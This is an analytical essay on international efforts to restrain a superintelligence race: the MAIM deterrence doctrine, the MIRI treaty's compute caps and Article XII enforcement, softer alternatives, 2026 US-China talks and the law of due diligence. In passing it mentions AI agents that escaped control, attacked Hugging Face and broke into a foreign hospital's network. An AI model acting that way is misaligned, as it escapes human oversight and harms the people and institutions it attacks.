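Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot observe one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending much less than American companies had on theirs. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites. A government that is ahead also has a reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

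These difficulties can lead a government to attack unnecessarily or to miss a real threat. Arnold imagines the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips, meant for a nationwide cloud service, for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. Each government would know that the other might make such a mistake, and might strike first to avoid being attacked because of one. Even careful spying could raise tensions, since an agent who monitors a project could also steal from it.

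Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that governments would misread one another and panic even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely.

They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response makes it easier for officials to act on a bad guess. Inspections are also hard to obtain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the argument circular. The threat of an attack is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. To break the circle, it might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, a kind of blackmail that states usually resist.

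OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, which suggests how hard it could be to monitor AI projects from abroad. A foreign intelligence service would have to learn about a secret project, work out what the project could do, choose a target and persuade its leaders to act.

Estimates differ on how much time a government would have to respond. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to him and other critics, say that most projections give months to years. Even with months, a government might have to rush. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and carrying it out would have meant bypassing the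 US government's usual procedures. Officials following those procedures might notice that the intelligence was wrong.

### Deciding what is forbidden

Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an unmistakable event. A state either fires a missile or does not, and its enemy can usually see the launch and tell where it came from. But AI improves in many small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which of them should provoke an attack. The state in the lead could keep each step so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing.

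Anthropic reports that AI does 26 per cent of its research with only high-level supervision, which nobody would call fully autonomous recursion. But if the share reached 60 per cent one spring and 85 per cent that summer, a foreign government would struggle to say which figure justified an attack, and might not trust either. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "It would depend." A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) treats the time when one state is on the cusp of AGI as a distinct phase of the race, but warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe AGI arriving.

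Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion is a usable red line, and that red lines don't need to be precise to deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, whose pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down and are probably more careful as a result.

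These examples show that a state can be vague about its response. They are less helpful when the forbidden act is hard to detect. Everyone would know if the power grid failed or a jet crossed a border, but an American company could begin a recursion using the same chips as the day before, and even its own staff might disagree about whether it had begun.

A closer nuclear parallel is the effort to stop countries from acquiring a bomb at all. Wildeford and Delaney mention that most countries are already forbidden even to build one. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, so they have a specific figure to argue about long before there is a bomb. MIRI wants similar red lines for AI, around making advanced chips and concentrating them in large data centres. Governments can observe both much more easily than they can judge an algorithm. Such limits would also stop a good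 deal of useful AI, which MIRI accepts because it wants to prevent advanced AI rather than manage its arrival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that earlier red lines could fit within MAIM if recursion proves too late a warning.

### What sabotage can achieve

A state may continue an AI project despite threats of sabotage if sabotage would only delay the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys. A threatened state therefore has little to lose by continuing, and it might succeed.

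MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a rival's AI project. Developers watch a model's performance throughout training, so they might notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that included MIRI's analyst, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. A few games among people interested in AI are weak evidence about real sabotage, but they do suggest that it is easier to begin sabotaging a project than to stop it altogether.

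A simple calculation, which is not in any of these works, shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *C* the cost of trying, *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *R* the value of whatever the state has if it holds back. It will race if

(1 − *s*) × *V* − *C* > *R*.

With *V* at 100, *C* at 5 and *R* at zero, the threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage is more than 95 per cent likely to work. If a rival would go ahead and dominate the state when it holds back, *R* might be −20, and the state will race even if sabotage is certain to succeed. But if its rivals hold back too, *R* might be 40, and sabotage that works just over 55 per cent of the time is enough. A threat to destroy something else worth 40 would have the same effect, but with a much greater risk of war. MAIM therefore depends heavily on what a state gets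 for holding back, and the threat may be useless without a credible promise that its rivals will hold back too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose less dangerous methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. They also doubt that a state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such resistance.

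All of this gives sabotage some value, though less than it would have if, as promised, no state dared to seek dominance. A six-month delay might be valuable if researchers used it to make the system safer. But if the owner used it to rebuild in secret, the attackers would have made an enemy and would no longer be able to monitor the project.

The owner could also make its computing harder to attack, for instance by training a model across many smaller sites or in underground data centres. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings too large and too hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting such a project would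 take so much time and money that the owner might fall behind.

People who disagree about how hard sabotage would be are partly talking about different tasks. An attacker might need to hit only a few buildings to interrupt one training run, but hundreds to keep a rich country from starting another. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that conventional weapons can hit such buildings, but those were just across the Gulf rather than across the Pacific.

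MAIM requires projects to stay open to spying and sabotage by rival governments, which also conflicts with another recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that developers keep terrorists and thieves away from their models. A company can't easily build security that stops a criminal gang but lets in Chinese intelligence, especially if the gang has capable AI of its own. A country that left its best models exposed for the sake of stability would accept some extra risk of misuse.

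### From sabotage to nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state may be too frightened of the consequences to carry out its threat of sabotage. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who took this seriously might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same sort of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If such a threat does deter cyber attacks, it also protects American AI projects from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

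Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, much as nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, became respectable after 1945. Whether the law would accept it is a separate question. In practice, much would depend on whether the attacked state agreed that it had been the aggressor, and a company that believed it was building a cure for cancer would not see its work as aggression.

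Their other answer is that gradual escalation gives both sides time to negotiate. Hidden sabotage is poorly suited to this, because if hackers spoil a training run and its owners blame bad luck, the project loses time but nobody receives a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even when the victim can't tell who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is itself discouraging. That may be true for a company deciding where to invest, but a government can't negotiate with an unknown attacker, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

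Open sabotage sends a clear message but pressures the victim to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States, China and Russia all have them.

Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, neither side could gain from attacking first because the other could still destroy it, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the policy. In an early critique that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would study the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, since MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Their objection makes several of the differences that Wildeford and Delaney list irrelevant, such as whether a state's weapons would survive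 a first strike, but it does not reassure a government that expects to be the target of that strike.

### Alternatives from 2026

Some of the critics have since proposed ways to keep the peace without threatening sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to watch those projects closely, and to keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Above all, he wants them to strengthen their power grids, computer networks and emergency services against whatever AI may do. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium".

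His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could survive the transition to AGI whatever form it took. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Both plans would have the United States protect and disperse its computing, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as destabilising.

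Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with better software in one year and better weapons some years later, so that no single moment offers total victory. He concedes that a sudden breakthrough could make governments act more rashly. The promise not to attack that he proposes would then have the same weakness as an American promise not to dominate, since either side could break its promise when the stakes were highest. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, so he relies more on resilience. A stronger power grid would help against hackers and the kind of escaped agents seen so far, but it would offer little protection against a superintelligence if Yudkowsky's description of one is correct.

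### Dominance, loss of control and misuse

Fear of being dominated gives rivals the most obvious motive for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state in danger of subjugation has reason to interfere even if it doesn't care about humanity. But this fear can't easily justify enforcement to other countries, because they would take sides in the rivalry.

Fear of losing control of AI could lead more countries to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would have good reason to worry if it began a recursion. On this view, sabotaging one project is not enough, because an escaped Chinese system would be as dangerous as an American one. A government that attacked a rival's project for this reason would have to stop its own as well.

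The two fears can also call for opposite actions. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that stealing a rival's model counts as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the countries. For a government worried about dominance, theft may be better than bombing, because it restores the balance without killing anyone. But theft makes matters worse for a government worried about loss of control, because it gives a second country a system that the first may not know how to control.

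MAIM helps least against misuse, because a terrorist group with a downloaded model has no large data centre to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mostly on nonproliferation to prevent misuse.

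## Treaties enforced against states that do not join

Under MAIM, each state decides which foreign AI projects it will not tolerate. A treaty would set the limits in advance, and its members would apply them to every state, including those that never signed. Scher and colleagues' November 2025 paper includes a full treaty of this kind, with articles and commentary.

Scher and colleagues would apply their treaty to non-members because they believe nobody yet knows how to make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe, so one reckless project could kill people everywhere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single ASI made by a non-member would be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear exchange.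 Members would therefore promise to halt their own work towards ASI and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against such work by anyone else.

### The limits and who would set them

The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These limits are low enough that the agreement would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

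The cap of 16 H100-equivalent chips outside supervised sites is meant to stop anyone from secretly breaking the training ban. The table shows how long 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take to reach each limit. The times are calculated from the chip's specifications and do not appear in the draft.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 15 days |
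| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than 4 years |

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, though it could admit others. Every council decision would need the consent of all members, and any member could veto decisions of the technical body that carries out the monitoring. Scher and colleagues argue that such a council reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small one can respond quickly.

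Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could adopt amendments without them. A country that disliked an amendment could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it began work on ASI. Leaving would therefore give it no more freedom to develop advanced AI, and it would lose the benefits of membership.

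### Pressure through trade

Most of the pressure on states that refuse to join would be economic, according to an essay by Scher and colleagues' group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Members would share the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help and a subsidy for monitoring. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services so that careless foreign firms could not undercut regulated ones. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, an outsider's existing stock would gradually lose its value.

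Such an embargo is plausible because a few companies control the hardware. American firms design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines TSMC needs. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories produce the main processors. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips.

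Members would also make it illegal for their own people to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research, at home or abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue such work would risk arrest.

These measures can hurt an outsider badly but require little authority over it, because a government can usually decide what its own companies sell and what its own citizens may do. Article XII, which deals with force, claims much more authority over outsiders.

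### What Article XII would allow

Article XII permits any member to take "protective actions" on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at developing ASI in breach of the agreement's limits.

This trigger would cover more than deliberate attempts to build ASI, because under the agreement's definitions members would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits was aimed at ASI. An attacker would have to show only how much computing a project used, without proving its purpose. This partly solves a problem with MAIM, whose red line depends on recognising an intelligence recursion from outside. But members would also assume that a drug company training a very large protein model without permission was trying to build a superintelligence.

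The article also treats states outside the treaty as though they could violate limits they never accepted. It justifies this by the right of self-defence, but whether that justification is legally valid is a separate question.

In ordinary cases, members would begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips, or use military force to destroy its hardware. The commentary mentions "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as a last resort, after all diplomacy has failed.

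Scher and colleagues include several safeguards against abuse. An action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review each action afterwards. If the council found an action unjustified, it could call for sanctions on the attacker or even recommend protective actions against that state. In return, members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements.

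But a member could skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The article justifies early action by the speed of ASI-related threats, so an attacker could describe almost any case as time-sensitive. The attacker would not need the council's permission, so one government could judge the evidence, choose the target and attack before anyone else had examined its reasons. The American officials who misread the evidence on Iraq would have met this standard easily, because they thought their evidence was credible.

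Similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues prefer to state it so that would-be violators know what to expect, and because written rules can limit abuse. This is reasonable, since states have bombed foreign weapons programmes without any such rules. But an attacker could also cite the rules as permission, and they would then do little to limit abuse unless the council was willing to condemn a powerful member.

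### Whether a founder could block an inspection of itself

Either founder could block a challenge inspection of its own sites, which is a visit at short notice to a place where someone suspects a violation. Any member could request one, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, and none of the articles on the council, inspections or disputes requires a member under suspicion to recuse itself. If China asked to inspect an American site, the United States could refuse its consent.

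Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has nearly the opposite rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even so, no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the other parties elect. A majority can order an inspection, so no country can block one alone. The United States and China might well refuse to join a treaty that lets other countries vote to send inspectors into their most secret buildings. The two-member council is therefore more realistic, but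 it gives up much of the inspectors' independence.

The veto would do less damage at declared data centres, where inspectors would initially have continuous access to the chips. It would matter most for suspected secret sites. For these, each founder would rely on its own spies and satellites, on information the technical body would have to share in full, and on whistleblowers, whom members would protect from retaliation and offer asylum.

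A founder might still suspect the other of cheating and be unable to send inspectors. It could then wait, complain or take protective action, and it would not need the council's approval to use force. Under the agreement's terms, China could bomb an American data centre more easily than it could inspect a hidden one. Between the two founders, the agreement would therefore still depend on the fear of sabotage, though both would know much more about each other's chips than they do under MAIM.

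### Who would face enforcement

The consensus rule also applies when the council reviews protective actions. Suppose the United States bombed a data centre in a country friendly to China, and China thought the attack unjustified. The council could not find against the United States without American consent. A small country that attacked its neighbour could not block a finding in this way.

Members may take protective actions but are not required to, so they could ignore an ally's violations and punish a rival's. Countries outside the treaty would have the least influence over these choices, because they could not complain through its dispute process.

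The agreement is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same ban on training as everyone else. The NPT allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire them. But the United States and China are also the states most able to build ASI, and they would be the hardest to coerce, since both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Enforcement would work best against countries that were further from building ASI.

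### Chips with ordinary uses

Chips are harder to judge than enriched uranium, because the same ones can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

Scher suggests ways to tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, since training usually requires large groups to exchange results constantly and answering questions does not. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work on another computer to check whether the owner described it honestly. Security features inside the chips could report what the chips were running, but a government that owned the chips would have time and expertise to tamper with them. Scher says all this research is at an early stage.

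The treaty in the book's supplement would require owners to switch off any chip if inspectors could not be sure what it was doing. That rule would be easy to enforce, but banks, hospitals and armies might lose systems that had nothing to do with ASI. A government could also make accusations to disrupt a competitor's industry.

### A shrinking target

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does today. The 16 chips that anyone could keep without supervision would finish the smaller run in about two weeks, instead of the four years they would need for the larger one.

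A single discovery can also bring sudden progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. If such improvements continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

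Their answer is to restrict the research itself. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to advanced AI. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher is much less confident about this part of the plan and calls it one of the weak points. A handful of people working on a new approach with common hardware would be very hard to find.

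He also warned in 2025 that verification would become much harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were working on. At Anthropic, AI systems already do about a quarter of the research with little supervision. The plan still assumes that governments can stop progress by watching a few thousand people, which is a weaker assumption now than when the plan was written.

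Enforcing a treaty by force would also become harder. Satellites can find a data centre that uses as much power as a town, but not 17 chips in an office building, and an air strike on that building would endanger everyone who works there.

### The risk of authoritarian abuse

The agreement would give governments central control over AI hardware and a reason to keep lists of scientists and question them. American and Chinese officials would conduct many of the interviews, and a scientist's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct. In a police state, this supervision would discourage scientists from revealing a secret government project. The anonymous reporting channels and offers of asylum are partly a response to this.

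Scher and colleagues reply that staying on the current course carries a far greater risk. If a company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and suggest narrow legal powers and openness to guard against abuse.

This reply is strong if ASI would otherwise arrive soon. Someone who doubts that has less reason to accept the reply, because the lists and interviews would begin at once, while the danger they are meant to prevent might never come. The halt could also last for decades, and governments rarely give up emergency powers quickly.

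### What North Korea and Iran show

The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue a forbidden technology. Both cases show that governments will try hard to stop such countries, but their efforts have had mixed success.

North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and later made them much harsher, but North Korea kept its weapons and built more. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop it. They consider such an outcome unacceptable for ASI, which they think nobody can be allowed to build even once.

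Iran stayed in the NPT and has faced almost every measure in Article XII: sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack, and air strikes by Israel and the United States in June 2025. It had not built a bomb by the time of the strikes. But it accepted the clearest limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 agreement, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so the strikes damaged the programme but also made it harder to see what remained.

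Pressure can therefore delay a determined government for years, especially if it comes with an offer worth accepting. A delay might be enough if researchers used it to solve the safety problem. But AI may allow less time than a nuclear programme, because countries would keep their existing chips under the agreement, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country could use these to break out quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

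Other differences make AI easier to control. North Korea has its own uranium, but no country outside the present supply chain can make competitive AI chips. Nuclear weapons also protect the government that owns them, whereas Scher argues that a misaligned ASI would kill its owners along with everyone else. A leader who believed this would have no reason to build one. Scher acknowledges, however, that people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear weapons. AI also belongs mostly to private companies and makes a lot of money, so more people have an interest in resisting a ban.

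### Designs that rely less on force

Other designs give up some of this power over outsiders, and so avoid some of the dangers.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti drafted in 2023, has the same ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and regulates systems above 10²¹. Member countries would report their large stocks of chips, rehearse how to stop a dangerous training run, and share an emergency hotline. They would report suspected projects to the Security Council and settle disputes among themselves peacefully. The articles on enforcement and disputes do not provide for armed force. Members would negotiate the creation of an international agency later.

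No government could start a war in the name of this treaty. But it offers little against a state that stays out, especially one with a Security Council veto or an ally that has one. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, went further in a June 2026 article in Persuasion. He proposed that members of a ban on superintelligence respond to a non-member's project with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, but did not mention air strikes.

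Because companies do most AI development, Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* draws on the example of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals. Under the ICC's principle of complementarity, the court acts only when national courts cannot or will not. An AI body could likewise leave penalties to the developer's home country unless that country could not or would not impose them. Pearce also admires the court's rules on cooperation, because a company, its engineers and its data centres may all be in different countries. He is especially concerned that a firm could do forbidden work in a country with lax rules and then profit from it elsewhere.

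Pearce does not expect states to make AI development an international crime, and proposes penalties like those in the EU's AI Act. For prohibited uses of AI, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The largest companies could face fines of billions of euros, which might well deter them. But a fine comes too late if a prohibited project succeeds and causes a catastrophe.

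The International Criminal Court depends on governments to make arrests, and the United States, China and Russia are not members. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member, welcomed him the following year instead of arresting him. A similar court for AI would probably have the most trouble with the countries where most advanced AI is developed.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose using market access instead. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to agree on common safety standards. AI companies would have to meet these standards, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits, to sell in any of these markets. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would work towards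 common red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

This is the most practical of these designs, because the participants would regulate sales in their own territory and could begin without permission from the United States or China. A company would be reluctant to lose access to half a dozen large markets, though it could ignore one small country. Acting together would also make it harder for the United States to punish any one participant for discriminating against American firms.

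The threat works only on a developer that wants to sell its systems. It would not stop a military project, a company that kept its best system for its own research, or one that released a model's weights for free. It is therefore better suited to preventing careless products than to stopping a race for superintelligence. LaForge and Orr hope it would also encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

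More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. Such an agency could set standards and investigate incidents even without power over unwilling states. Anything more would depend on what its members let it inspect and how they treated states that refused, and the other designs differ on both points.

### Where governments stand

No government has adopted the MIRI agreement or anything close to it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

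The United Nations has brought more countries into the discussion without giving anyone the power to enforce limits on AI. Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN then launched a commission of more than 40 political leaders, officials and company executives to widen access to AI and build trust, not to regulate it. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as calling agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible".

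In September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk proposed that a smaller group, the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chain, should at least agree on common red lines. He also called for independent verification, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН*, a Bulgarian news report. These are nearly the same countries the MIRI plan needs. Later that month, other leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, but also wanted practical solutions.

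Some national politicians also support a ban, though none of those cited here speaks for a government. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits on superintelligence, up to and including prohibition. US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI. Former Irish president Mary Robinson said in November that she would "definitely" pause AI, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

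The most important talks are between the United States and China. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The arrangement also includes a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China publicly called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

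In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. Scher and colleagues recommend similar hotlines as preparation for their agreement, and the gradual version of their plan includes secure channels between officials at an early stage. A hotline might have helped in a case like the Medicare intrusion, which the Australian government complained it had learned about too late. But it depends on each side's willingness to report its own accidents, and it gives neither side the right to check on the other.

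Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's official news agency, Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting included the agreement, so nobody outside the talks can know exactly what either leader promised.

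Trump also repeated at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he said superintelligence needed watching. So for now, one of the two governments that would share control of the MIRI council rejects the idea behind it. The United States and China also remain rivals over hardware. Bessent says the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so under the MIRI agreement a Chinese company could not keep 17 of them together without international supervision.

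## Whether international law allows coercion

A government that wanted to coerce another over AI would have to justify itself under existing law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, list the exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. A state may use force if the other state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Different rules govern pressure short of force, and some of them depend on whether the country where the danger starts has itself broken a legal duty.

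### What a state owes its neighbours

The no-harm rule originated in a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington state in the 1920s and 1930s. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

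In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) stated the duty more broadly, ruling that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

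The court also ruled against Britain, holding that its navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's permission three weeks after the explosions, partly to collect the mines as evidence. A government that broke into a foreign data centre to find proof of a dangerous training run would be in much the same position.

The standard of care in these cases is called due diligence. A state must take the precautions that are reasonable for a country with its knowledge and resources, but it does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm. Under the articles, a state should require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess the danger to other countries, notify and consult them, and warn them of any emergency without delay. The articles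 are not a treaty, but courts have accepted parts of the duty to prevent harm as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must.

The Commission included activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which seems to describe advanced AI, but the articles cover only harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". The Commission's commentary reads this phrase narrowly. A stockpile of weapons is covered because it might explode, but not because somebody might use the weapons in a war, since that would depend on a human decision and not on the physical properties of the weapons.

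These articles fit software badly because their commentary asks for a physical link between the activity and the harm. An agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network does harm through code and through the choices it makes, and an open-weight model does harm only when somebody uses it. A resulting blackout or epidemic may be physical enough to count as harm under the articles, but the link would still be missing. The Corfu Channel rule has no such limit and is a better basis for a duty to control AI developers.

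Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that due diligence "arguably" applies to states that let companies develop or deploy AI agents on their territory, whether the harm comes from a malfunction or misuse. Reasonable care would probably mean knowing who trains the most capable systems, requiring tests and monitoring, and warning foreign victims promptly. Australia says no prompt warning came after the Medicare intrusion. But a state is normally responsible only for harm it could foresee, and an agent may do something nobody predicted. As companies report more incidents, states will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

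Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on 11 norms for the use of information technology, including that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts. According to the Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the group took a decade to establish that international law applies to cyberspace, and the norms remain voluntary. It is also unclear who owes due diligence when several countries are involved. Tran notes that when a company builds a chatbot on a foreign model, the responsibility of the model's supplier is legally unsettled.

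Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a much stronger duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

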